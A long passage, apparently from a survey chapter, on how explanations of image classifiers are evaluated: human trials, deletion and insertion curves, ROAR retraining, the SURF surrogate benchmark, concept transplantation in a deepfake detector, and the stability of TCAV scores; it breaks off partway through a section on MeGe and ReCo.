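Cost is the most common complaint about human trials, but it depends on what is being evaluated. A trial of a method needs only a sample of its explanations, which is cheap. Kim, Meister and colleagues paid $70 for one GradCAM study with 50 people, and Colin and colleagues put the price of testing one method in one scenario at $50. Both groups conclude that cost is no reason to avoid human trials. Kim, Meister and colleagues say the real burden is the time and skill it takes to design a study, which they tried to reduce by releasing their code. Testing every concept separately is far more expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, or about $3.60 each. At that rate, testing a sparse autoencoder with 100,000 entries would cost around $360,000. Trials can therefore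 compare methods, but an analyst who wants to know whether one particular concept is sound will rarely have a trial to consult.

A more serious objection is that the result depends on the task and the participants. Plain Saliency was among the worst methods in the wolf scenario and tied for best in the leaf scenario, so a ranking from one would have misled anyone working on the other. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not suit an expert. Borowski and colleagues found no such difference between novices and experts, but they tested 23 people on a task that needs little expertise. Kim, Meister and colleagues admit that their setting is far from real use and say they would have liked to test bird experts.

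The design of a trial can also change the explanation under test. ProtoTree's bird model has 511 decision nodes, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so HIVE's participants made only the last two decisions. Participants judging ProtoPNet saw its matches between patches without most of the numbers. Colin and colleagues object that complexity is a property of an explanation, and that removing it makes the comparison unfair. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for hiding the activation values and for grouping the prototypes by class, which is not how such models reach a decision. It also argues that people give unreliable answers when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. Kim, Meister and colleagues say they tried to present each method as favourably as they could. If so, ProtoTree's poor scores count more heavily against it, since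 people struggled even with the easy version. They had little trouble with decision trees in general, and answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple one correctly.

Doshi-Velez and Kim had expected results to vary by task. They proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, so that researchers could look for the task features that determine which explanations work. On this view, an explanation is good for a particular purpose, and a trial is adequate if it specifies the purpose it tests. This is a fair answer for someone choosing a tool, but less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the network relies on stripes, because the answer can't depend on who is asking.

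The remaining objection is that trials favour familiarity. People learn more easily from concepts they already have words for, and they use what they already know about foxes and wolves during the test. Researchers have good ways to limit the effect of prior knowledge of the classes. Kim, Meister and colleagues hid the class names and used obscure birds, and Colin and colleagues chose images that the network got wrong half the time.

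A false explanation is harder to catch when its concept is familiar. Suppose a network recognises basketball by the jerseys, but an explanation attributes this to the ball. The ball would do very well in a recognition test like the one for ConEx. Forward simulation would expose the error only if the test included pictures with a ball and no jersey, or the reverse, where a person who believed the explanation would make wrong predictions. Ghorbani and colleagues found that such pictures are rare in ImageNet, so on a random sample of its basketball pictures the false explanation would score almost as well as the true one. Someone has to suspect the jerseys first, then find such pictures or make them by editing the jerseys out.

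## The view that interventions on the model should decide

Researchers who hold this view treat an explanation as a set of predictions about what the network will do when someone changes its input or its activations, and they call the explanation faithful to the extent that those predictions come true. For example, an analyst can edit the jerseys out of a basketball picture and run the classifier again. An explanation that attributes the basketball score to the jerseys implies that the score will fall, whereas one that attributes it to the ball implies that the score will hardly change.

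Interventions test an explanation without relying on human judgement. In 2018 researchers often graded a saliency map by how well it matched a box that people had drawn around the object. *RISE* (2018), a paper on saliency maps, objected that this comparison can't show whether the map identifies the true cause of the network's decision. For example, a box around a goldfish marks where the fish is, but the network may have recognised it by the water. Supporters of interventions disagree mostly about how to carry them out.

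### Deletion curves

The early tests of this kind worked on pixels. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) destroys an image region by region, starting with the regions that a heatmap marks as most relevant, and records the class score after each step. It then repeats the process in reverse order. If the heatmap is right, the score drops at once in the first run and stays high for most of the second, so a larger area between the two curves indicates a better heatmap. But the area also depends on how good the classifier is and on how well the procedure removes information without adding spurious structure to the image, so a small area doesn't always mean that the heatmap is wrong.

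*RISE* proposed two variants, deletion and insertion, which favour different maps. Deletion is the measure that Colin and colleagues compared with their human trials, and a small area under its probability curve is good. Insertion starts from a baseline image without the picture's content and adds the pixels in order of importance, so a large area is good. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the real photograph and stays near it for a while, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image, which was black in that paper. Spread-out maps do well on insertion because they bring in useful secondary detail early, and sharp maps do well on deletion. The paper found this trade-off within a single method by changing only how finely the image was divided.

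Ghorbani and colleagues applied both ideas to concepts when they tested ACE. The *smallest destroying concepts* are the smallest set whose removal makes the network's prediction wrong, and the *smallest sufficient concepts* are the smallest set that is enough for a correct prediction. Research on text classifiers uses a similar pair of scores, called comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The researchers cut 1,000 ImageNet pictures from 100 classes into segments, assigned each segment to the concept whose examples it most resembled, and removed or added the segments one concept at a time. Removing the top five concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had classified correctly. Adding only the top five restored roughly 80% of its original accuracy.

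They also scattered segments of each class's four most important concepts at random over a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. For example, it classified scattered pieces of zebra skin as "zebra". This is good evidence that the concepts suffice for the prediction, but it also shows that the network assigns classes to pictures quite unlike the ones it was trained on, which matters for the objections below.

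### One curve in numbers

CRAFT deletes concepts from the activation instead of the picture. The program sets the concept's amount in the factorisation to zero, rebuilds the activation and runs the upper half of the network. At the last layer the logit is a weighted sum, so each concept contributes its amount times a fixed effect per unit. Suppose a zebra picture breaks down like this:

| Concept | Amount in the picture | Effect of one unit on the zebra logit | Contribution |
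|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Mane | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Grass | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Sky | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The logit is 10. One explanation ranks the concepts by contribution, and deleting them in that order takes the logit through 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0. Another ranks them by amount, which puts grass first because grass fills the picture, followed by stripes, sky and mane. The logit then goes through 10, 9, 4, 3 and 0. If we join the points with straight lines and let the horizontal axis run from 0 to 1, the areas are

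$$\tfrac14\big(\tfrac{10}{2} + 5 + 2 + 1 + \tfrac{0}{2}\big) = 3.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac14\big(\tfrac{10}{2} + 9 + 4 + 3 + \tfrac{0}{2}\big) = 5.25 .$$

The average over all possible orders is 5, so ranking by amount is slightly worse than shuffling.

No order can beat 3.25 here, because deleting the stripes lowers the score by 5 whether or not the mane has already been deleted. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) proves the general result that, in the last layer, four common importance methods (gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE) all give the best possible deletion and insertion curves. A perfect curve there shows that the contributions were sorted correctly, but it doesn't distinguish the four methods. In earlier layers, the rest of the network isn't a simple sum. The mane might count only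 when there are stripes, and then the proof no longer applies.

### What deletion leaves behind

There is no agreed way to delete a concept. Kumar and Ahuja, in the 2026 conference version of their paper, list how developers did it when testing their own methods. The test for ACE painted the concept's pixels grey. The test for MCD filled the region with invented background, and the one for its successor, HU-MCD, masked the region so that the network would ignore it. CDISCO had two tests, one that painted pixels grey and one that set some of the network's weights to zero. The test for CRAFT set the concept's amount to zero. Nobody had compared these tests with each other.

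Kumar and Ahuja doubt that any baseline value, such as grey or zero, can completely remove one concept without affecting others. Painting over a zebra's stripes also removes the texture of its coat and leaves a grey, zebra-shaped patch. The FunnyBirds benchmark avoids this by using synthetic birds that software can redraw without a beak. Removing a concept from the activations has the same problem because concept directions overlap. If the direction for stripes is $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ and the direction for manes is $(1,\ 0)$, then subtracting one unit of stripes also reduces the activation's component along the mane direction by 0.8. Averaging the output over all plausible replacements for a feature is a more accurate way to remove it, but takes a lot of computation.

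Their other objection is that the altered picture or activation may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output there may have little to do with how it treats ordinary pictures. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers hid a model's reliance on undesirable features from explanation methods that use unrealistic inputs, by changing the model's behaviour on such inputs only. They conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and decline to use them even for comparison.

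In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) had already measured how much unfamiliar input can distort such a test. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A standard network, ResNet-50, gets 76.68% of clean pictures right, but it got only 0.5% of the altered ones right. When they trained new networks on pictures altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of what a classifier needs, and the original network had failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

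### What retraining fixes and what it changes

Hooker and colleagues built a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") on this finding. For each saliency method, they computed a map for every training and test picture and replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then trained new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures and measured their accuracy on the altered test pictures. Under ROAR, a larger fall in accuracy means a better map. They compared 18 methods on three datasets and trained five networks for every altered dataset. The two controls, a random ranking of the pixels and an edge-detecting filter, did not use the network.

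Three basic methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal, though they had seemed to work when the model was not retrained. Two others, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both make many maps of a picture with noise added. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of those maps, and VarGrad takes their variance.

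An artificial example shows why retraining helps. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, deleting features in this order made accuracy fall fairly quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features (75% of the total) had been deleted.

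The drawback of retraining is that it produces a different network from the one the maps explain, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. But if accuracy doesn't drop, a faithful explanation can get a bad score. Suppose a classifier recognises basketball by the jerseys and an explanation correctly highlights them. If we remove the jerseys from every picture and retrain, the new network can learn to use the ball instead, and its accuracy barely changes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can mask each other's importance, and expect accuracy to drop sharply at the level where the last of them is removed. That drop would show that jerseys and balls are redundant in the data, but not which of them the original network used.

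*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) makes a related criticism, with a proof. It describes pictures of two pixels, each black or white at random, where the label is the colour of the first pixel. An accurate map points to whichever pixel the network relies on, which for a badly trained network may be the second. A map that always points to the first pixel contains no information about the network, yet it gets the better ROAR score, because deleting the first pixel always destroys the label. ROAR therefore favours maps that find the pixels with information about the label, which isn't quite the same as finding the pixels the network used.

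They then tested real networks by blurring each finished map. The blurring used neither the network nor the image, so it could not make a map more informative. Yet it lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons for ROAD, a variant designed to reduce ROAR's confounds.

Song and colleagues trace the effect to the shape of the deleted area. On bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was deleted, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same total size was deleted. Scattered pixels have neighbours that show nearly the same thing, whereas a rectangle can remove a whole head. The same effect appeared earlier in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). Its method did slightly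 worse on ROAR than GradCAM, which makes smooth maps, but matched GradCAM once its maps were smoothed too.

This also casts some doubt on the methods that won the original benchmark. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the losing methods removed pixels spread across the picture, so part of the gap may be due to the shape of the removed region. Their finding that unfamiliar inputs can invalidate a deletion test doesn't depend on the ranking and seems secure.

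### A surrogate simple enough to follow

Kumar and Ahuja prefer a test that alters nothing. They measure faithfulness by how closely a surrogate reproduces the network's output over all inputs.

Two earlier concept methods had their own surrogates. ICE rebuilds the activation from the concepts and passes it through the network's own final layer. ConceptSHAP, which looks for a set of concepts sufficient for the prediction, trains a small two-layer network to rebuild the activation. Kumar and Ahuja object that these surrogates perform computations that a reader of the explanation cannot. Someone who is told "stripes 2.5, mane 1" has to infer "zebra" in their head. If the surrogate needs a million trained weights for this step, a high score is weak evidence that the explanation is good. Both surrogates also ignore the importance that the explanation gives each concept, so wrong importances would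 not change the score, and both measure errors on only one class.

Their replacement, SURF ("surrogate faithfulness"), is the sum from the zebra table. For a network that condenses each picture to a single activation before its last layer, the estimated logit of class $i$ is

$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k},$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the amount of the class's $k$-th concept in the picture and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the importance that the explanation gives it. There is nothing to train. The form is fair to a correct explanation because the network's last layer is itself a weighted sum.

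SURF reports two errors, both over all $C$ classes and a set $V$ of test pictures. With $y$ for the network's logits, $p$ for its probabilities and hats for the surrogate's versions,

$$\text{SURF}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|V|\,C}\sum_{x \in V}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |y_i - \hat y_i|, \qquad \text{SURF}_{\text{EMD}} = \frac{1}{2|V|}\sum_{x \in V}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |p_i - \hat p_i| .$$

Here $p_i$ is a probability, not an amount of a concept. The second error is the share of probability that must move between classes to make the two outputs equal. Suppose the network gives zebra 0.90, horse 0.08 and cow 0.02, and the surrogate gives 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. The absolute differences add up to 0.60, and the error is half of that, 0.30. Both put zebra first, so a test that compares only the top class would show no error.

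### Random concepts as a check on the test

A measure of faithfulness is hard to check for the same reason an explanation is, because there is no ground truth to compare it with. Kumar and Ahuja therefore made three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. The first is perfect because it consists of the last layer's own weights. Each class has one concept, whose direction is that of the class's weight vector and whose importance is the vector's length. The second explanation has the true directions but random importances, and the third has random directions and importances. The network was a ResNet-50 adapted to Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories.

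The table gives the probability error for each surrogate and, in brackets, the share of pictures for which the surrogate and the network gave the same top class.

| Surrogate | True concepts, true importances | True concepts, random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's (standard training) | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.125 (97.6%) |
| ICE's | 0.000 (100%) | 0.000 (100%) | 0.882 (3.3%) |
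| SURF | 0.000 (100%) | 0.862 (97.5%) | 0.883 (1.3%) |

ConceptSHAP's surrogate rated random concepts far above the network's own. ICE's surrogate detected random concepts but not random importances, because it never uses importances. Only SURF ranked all three explanations correctly, and its logit error also put them in the right order, with values of 0, 2.70 and 3.17.

This is an easy test, since an explanation method in real use will rarely be as bad as random numbers, but a measure that fails it shouldn't be trusted with finer distinctions. Even with random importances, the surrogate chose the network's class almost every time (the bracketed 97.5%), so agreement on the top class is weak evidence that an explanation has its importances right.

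### The benchmark results

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to test seven concept discovery methods, allowing each five concepts per class. The rank correlation in the last column measures how closely the surrogate's ranking of all the classes matches the network's, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
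| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even with the best one, the sparse autoencoder, about a fifth of the probability is assigned to the wrong classes. The supplement by Kumar and Ahuja reports that its probability error on two other networks was 0.226 (InceptionV3) and 0.567 (VGG11), so the error isn't reliably low.

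CRAFT's errors are about the same as those of completely random concepts on the same network, which had a logit error of 3.17 and a probability error of 0.883. Yet CRAFT picks the network's top class 90.6% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the random concepts. A surrogate can pick the right class and still have a large error. If the network assigns 90% probability to one class and a surrogate spreads its probability almost evenly over 101 classes, the probability error is about 0.89 even when the surrogate ranks the right class slightly ahead of the others. A surrogate with CRAFT's numbers could therefore get the top class right and nearly everything else wrong, including the network's confidence.

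How serious this is depends on what the explanation was for. CRAFT looks for zebra concepts in pictures that the network classifies as zebras. SURF also uses those concepts to compute the zebra logit for a picture of a chair, which they were never meant for, and Kumar and Ahuja give this as one of two likely reasons for the poor results. They count it against the methods, since the network does compute a zebra logit for every picture of a chair. A defender of CRAFT could reply that it wasn't designed to explain why a chair isn't a zebra.

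The other likely reason, which is harder to excuse, is that most of the methods choose concepts without requiring them to reproduce the logits. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD account for the whole logit only by including a remainder that has no interpretation and that they can't show to the user. SURF leaves this remainder out.

The pattern was similar on other tasks. For a network that predicts face attributes, MCD reached 96.6% attribute accuracy, the sparse autoencoder 81.9% and ICE 76.1%, while CDISCO, ConceptSHAP and CRAFT were at chance or below. For a network that estimates age, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

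Adding concepts didn't reliably help. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD beat MCD only when both used few concepts, although its developers had reported, based on a deletion test, that it was more faithful.

SURF works only on the last layer, which is a serious limit. In earlier layers, the path from concepts to logits is not a weighted sum, and Kumar and Ahuja leave those layers to future work. Also, the explanation that gets a perfect score is the network's own weights, with one concept per class. It would read "this is a zebra because the zebra direction is strong", which is faithful to the network but doesn't help anyone understand it. Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting SURF alongside a separate analysis of whether people can understand the concepts.

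A surrogate with good average agreement can also mislead an analyst who wants to know what a network has learned beyond the obvious. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numbers rather than classes. Some surrogates matched their network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over a simple model, and several predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on that data.

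### Transplanting concepts between faces

A recent experiment on deepfake detectors also alters activations, but sets them to values from real pictures instead of zeros. Deepfakes are pictures or videos in which software has swapped or animated a face. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) studied a detector that labels faces "real" or "fake". They extracted 16 concept directions from one of its later layers and gave most of them names such as "fake mouth" and "real nose".

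They split each activation into a neutral part, where every concept detector is exactly undecided, and the amounts by which the picture departs from it along each concept direction. For a source picture $s$ and a target picture $t$, they built the activation

$$X_{\text{syn}} = X_{bc,s} + S^{\mathsf T} u_t ,$$

where $X_{bc,s}$ is the neutral part of the source, $S$ holds the concept directions and $u_t$ holds the target's amounts. Then they ran the rest of the detector. If the concepts carry the decision, the detector should answer as it did for the target. It did so 87.34% of the time. In another test, they took pictures that the detector had misclassified and added or removed concepts to push it towards the right answer, which succeeded for 99.8% of them.

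The transfer result is evidence that these 16 amounts determine much of the decision, because the neutral part came from another face and usually didn't override them. Using amounts from a real picture also keeps the activation closer to those the detector normally produces than using zeros would, although the detector has still never processed this combination.

However, the 87.34% should be compared with a baseline. About 78% of the test pictures are fakes. If the pairs were random and the detector mostly accurate, always answering "fake" would agree with the target about 78% of the time, and leaving the source untouched would agree about 66% of the time. Vanian and colleagues report no control with random directions either, which matters here because around 25 directions account for over 90% of the variation in this layer. Copying the amounts along almost any 16 of them might copy much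 of the target's activation, and its answer with it. They also chose the number of concepts, 16, partly by looking at these same two scores, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

The 99.8% success rate shows that pushing along these directions can control the detector's output. However, the detector has only two answers, and Vanian and colleagues knew which one they wanted when they chose the changes. Their success doesn't show that the concepts they changed caused the detector's mistake on the original picture, because changing one concept can correct a mistake that something else caused.

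Neither test measures whether the concepts' names are accurate. The concept called "fake forehead" is active in 99.9% of the real test pictures and practically all the fakes, and it overlaps hair more than any other part of the picture. Swapping its label with "real nose" would leave the directions, the amounts and both scores unchanged.

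## The view that an explanation should survive resampled data

Suppose an analyst runs TCAV on a classifier and gets a score of 0.7 for the concept "striped". She then draws a new set of random pictures, runs the method again and gets 0.5. On the usual interpretation, the first score means that stripes push towards the class and the second that they have no consistent influence. The classifier is the same in both runs, so she knows that at least one of the scores is wrong, even though she doesn't know which.

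Researchers who hold this view treat an explanation as a measurement. If a finding vanishes when someone redraws the sample, they regard it as noise, however sensible it looked. An explanation is *stable* if it comes out nearly the same with a new data sample or a new random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Checking stability requires more computing time but no ground truth. Passing the check doesn't show that an explanation is correct, since a method may repeat the same mistake every time.

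An analyst can resample the random images used to train a CAV, resample the classifier's training data, or change the random seed of a concept-discovery program.

### The significance test in TCAV

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues saw this as a pitfall of their own method and added a significance test. The analyst keeps the concept pictures and fits the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures. Each CAV gives a TCAV score. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5. For $s$ runs with average score $\bar T$ and standard deviation $d$, the test statistic is

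$$t = \frac{\bar T - 0.5}{d/\sqrt{s}},$$

and a value far from zero in either direction counts as significant. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They use two, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

The test caught at least one spurious result. In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras. The test rejected the dotted CAVs in that layer, and among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept. This is encouraging, but the dotted result is easy to recognize as spurious because everyone knows what a zebra looks like. It would be much harder to recognize a spurious result for an unfamiliar class.

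A concept can pass the test without being important. Suppose the 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then $t$ is about 4.5, which is highly significant, even though the concept has a positive influence on barely more than half of the images. With only ten runs and the same average and standard deviation, $t$ would be 0.6 and the concept would fail, so the number of runs affects which concepts pass.

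The test also uses the same concept pictures in every run. If a "concept" consisted of 30 unrelated photographs, their average activation would still differ from that of random pictures in some direction by chance. Because every run includes the same 30 photographs, that difference would recur, and the scores could fall on the same side of 0.5 in all 500 runs. A meaningless CAV might then pass. Redrawing the concept pictures too would help, but they are scarce. Broden, a widely used collection of labelled concept pictures, has about 50 per concept on average.

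### More random pictures, same uncertain score

That figure is from Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, who wanted to know how many random pictures are enough. They hold the concept pictures fixed and let the number $N$ of random pictures grow, since random pictures cost almost nothing. For CAVs from logistic regression, a common type of linear classifier, they prove that

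$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

where $v_N$ is the CAV from $N$ random pictures, $v_\infty$ is the direction it settles on, and $\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma)$ is a bell curve in many dimensions. The variance of the CAV (the sum of the variances of its entries) thus shrinks as $1/N$, and ten times as many pictures give a tenth of the variance. The proof assumes that the random pictures surround the average concept picture on every side in activation space. It also assumes that the CAV settles on some direction at all, so what it adds is mainly the speed.

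The variance of an image's concept sensitivity therefore shrinks at the same rate and is roughly $g^{\mathsf T}\Sigma g / N$, where $g$ is the gradient of the logit for that image.

Wenkmann and Garreau checked this on a ResNet-50 with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". They increased $N$ from 10 to 300, computed 50 CAVs at each size from a pool of 1,000 pictures, and repeated the whole experiment ten times. The variance of the CAVs fell at about the predicted rate. It did so for three other image networks too, and for models that process text, tables, or images and text together. (All the redraws came from one pool; switching to a different probe dataset can change a CAV far more.)

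The variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off, and in most settings it stayed roughly constant while the CAV became steadily more precise. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this largely to *borderline* images, whose sensitivity is close to zero. The score uses only the sign of each image's sensitivity, so a tiny change in the CAV can flip a borderline image's sign and completely change whether it counts toward the score.

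This can happen in the toy zebra example from the introduction to TCAV, where the CAV for "striped" was $(0.8,\ 0.6)$. Suppose new random pictures tilt it by about 11 degrees, to $(0.9,\ 0.436)$. The last two columns of the table are for a smooth vote, a remedy described later.

| Zebra image | Sensitivity, old CAV | Sensitivity, new CAV | Smooth vote, old CAV | Smooth vote, new CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
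| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.68 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| **Score** | **0.8** | **0.6** | **0.70** | **0.66** |

The third sensitivity drops from 0.12 to −0.008, which lowers the TCAV score from 0.8 to 0.6. The fourth changes by more but stays negative, so it doesn't affect the score.

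More zebra photographs wouldn't necessarily average out these flips. All the images share one CAV, so borderline images with similar gradients flip together.

How long the flipping goes on depends on how close to the border an image is. *α-TCAV* models the sensitivity of one image as a draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$. The probability that the image votes "positive" is then

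$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If $\mu$ is exactly zero, $p$ is 0.5 and the variance of the vote, $p(1-p)$, is 0.25 for any number of pictures. If $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.05, the image votes "positive" 69% of the time with 100 pictures, 94% with 1,000 and practically always with 10,000. On this model, only perfectly neutral images keep flipping for ever. The others settle eventually, but perhaps at sample sizes well beyond the 300 that Wenkmann and Garreau tried.

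### Votes that count by degree

The remedy in *α-TCAV*, which appeared in May 2026, is to replace the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one:

$$\text{score}_\alpha = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\big(\alpha\, S_{C,k,l}(x)\big).$$

A sensitivity far above zero counts as nearly 1, one far below zero as nearly 0, and one close to zero as about one half. The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharp the transition is. A very large $\alpha$ gives the ordinary TCAV score, and an $\alpha$ near zero makes every vote about 0.5. The table uses $\alpha = 5$. When the CAV tilts, the third image's vote falls from 0.73 to 0.48 instead of from 1 to 0, so the score falls only from about 0.70 to 0.66.

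If $\alpha = \sqrt{N}/\sigma$, which is one divided by the standard error of the sensitivity, the vote equals the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive. This assumes that all values of $\mu$ were equally likely beforehand, and "true" means the value that an unlimited supply of pictures would give. In the toy example, a standard error of 0.2 would give $\alpha = 5$. The third image's old sensitivity of 0.12 would then be 0.6 standard errors above zero, and we could be 73% confident that the true sensitivity is positive.

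The standard error differs between images because their gradients differ, so the full method divides each sensitivity $S$ by its own standard error $\tau$ and uses the vote $\Phi(S/\tau)$. If the CAV is the average concept activation minus the average random activation, $\tau$ is the ordinary standard error of a difference between two averages.

With this choice of $\alpha$, a smooth vote only partly addresses the complaint that TCAV ignores the size of an effect, because the vote depends on the effect's size relative to the noise. As the number of pictures grows, the noise shrinks, and even a tiny positive sensitivity counts as a full vote. An analyst who wants to know how much stripes matter still has to look at the sensitivities.

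### One CAV or many

Wenkmann and Garreau propose a different remedy, close to what Kim and colleagues did originally. They divide a fixed number of random pictures into $s$ sets, fit a CAV to each and average the $s$ scores. If the variance of a single score hardly depends on the number of pictures used, smaller sets barely increase it, and averaging divides the variance by $s$. When they tried this with 2,000 random pictures, the variance of the average fell at about that rate.

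They advise the opposite, using one large set, for someone who needs the direction itself, for example to remove a bias from a network by editing its activations. They also recommend the simple difference of averages, which earlier work had found to be about 46 times faster than logistic regression. In their tests, it was at least as stable as logistic regression for the same computing time.

*α-TCAV* disputes the advice to split the budget across CAVs when computing scores. Splitting gives each CAV fewer pictures and more noise, and noisier CAVs pull the average vote towards 0.5. We can use the normal model to calculate this effect for two images, one that is exactly neutral and one whose true sensitivity is two standard errors above zero when a single CAV uses the whole budget.

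| Procedure, same total budget | Neutral image: average vote | Neutral image: variance | Positive image: average vote | Positive image: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CAV, yes-or-no vote | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.98 | 0.022 |
| Five CAVs, yes-or-no votes averaged | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.81 | 0.030 |
| Twenty CAVs, yes-or-no votes averaged | 0.50 | 0.013 | 0.67 | 0.011 |
| One CAV, smooth vote matched to five CAVs | 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.81 | 0.015 |
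| One CAV, smooth vote as a probability | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.92 | 0.017 |

Splitting clearly helps with the neutral image, and Wenkmann and Garreau are right about the images that worried them. For the positive image, five CAVs give a slightly higher variance than one. Twenty give a lower variance, but they do so by moving the score away from the value it was supposed to estimate. The average vote is now 0.67, which makes a definitely positive image look doubtful.

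The fourth row uses $\alpha = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{N/(s-1)}$ with $s = 5$. This gives the same average vote as five separate CAVs, and under the model its variance is never larger. An analyst who is content with the averages from splitting can therefore get them with less noise from one CAV and a smooth vote.

*α-TCAV* reports a test on CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled by attribute. The test covered ten attributes and ten species on three networks, with budgets of 40, 160 and 400 pictures and 250 redraws for each setting. Of the four methods, the smooth score matched to five CAVs had the lowest variance, and ordinary TCAV with one CAV had the highest. As the budget grew, the variance of the class scores fell for every method, including ordinary TCAV, though generally more slowly than $1/N$. The plateau that Wenkmann and Garreau found is therefore common but not universal.

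Smoothing barely changed how the concepts ranked. The dispute therefore matters much more to someone who reports a score of 0.7 as a finding in its own right than to someone who only wants to know whether stripes matter more than dots. On the evidence so far, *α-TCAV* has the better argument about scores, though its supporting experiment used one dataset and one type of network. Its smooth vote also can't correct a CAV that consistently points in the wrong direction.

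### Retraining the classifier

All these redraws keep the classifier fixed. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, redraw its training data instead. They reason that a network that recognises pandas by the black patches around their eyes should still do so when one panda photograph is missing from the training data. The idea comes from learning theory, where a learning procedure tends to work well on new examples if removing one training example changes its result little.

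They split the data into five parts, or folds, and train five networks, each on all but one fold. Take a picture $x$ from fold $i$. Network $i$ has never seen it, but each other network $j$ has. Both networks get an explanation of their answer for $x$, in this case a saliency map, and the distance between the two maps is

$$\delta_x^{(i,j)} = 1 - \big|\rho\big(\phi_x^{(i)}, \phi_x^{(j)}\big)\big|,$$

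where $\phi_x^{(i)}$ is the map for network $i$ and $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two maps' pixel values.

The distances go into two groups. The group $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ holds those for which both networks classified the picture correctly, and $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$ holds those for which exactly one did. Pairs in which both were wrong don't count. *Mean generalisability*, or MeGe, uses the first group only:

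$$\text{MeGe} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}^{=}|}\sum_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}^{=}} \delta\right)^{-1}.$$

It is 1 if the maps always agree and lower if they don't. *Relative consistency*, or ReCo, rests on the idea that one explanation shouldn't account for two contradictory answers. Maps should therefore differ more when the networks disagree. With $\mathcal{S}$ for the two groups together, ReCo looks for the threshold $\gamma$ that best separates them:

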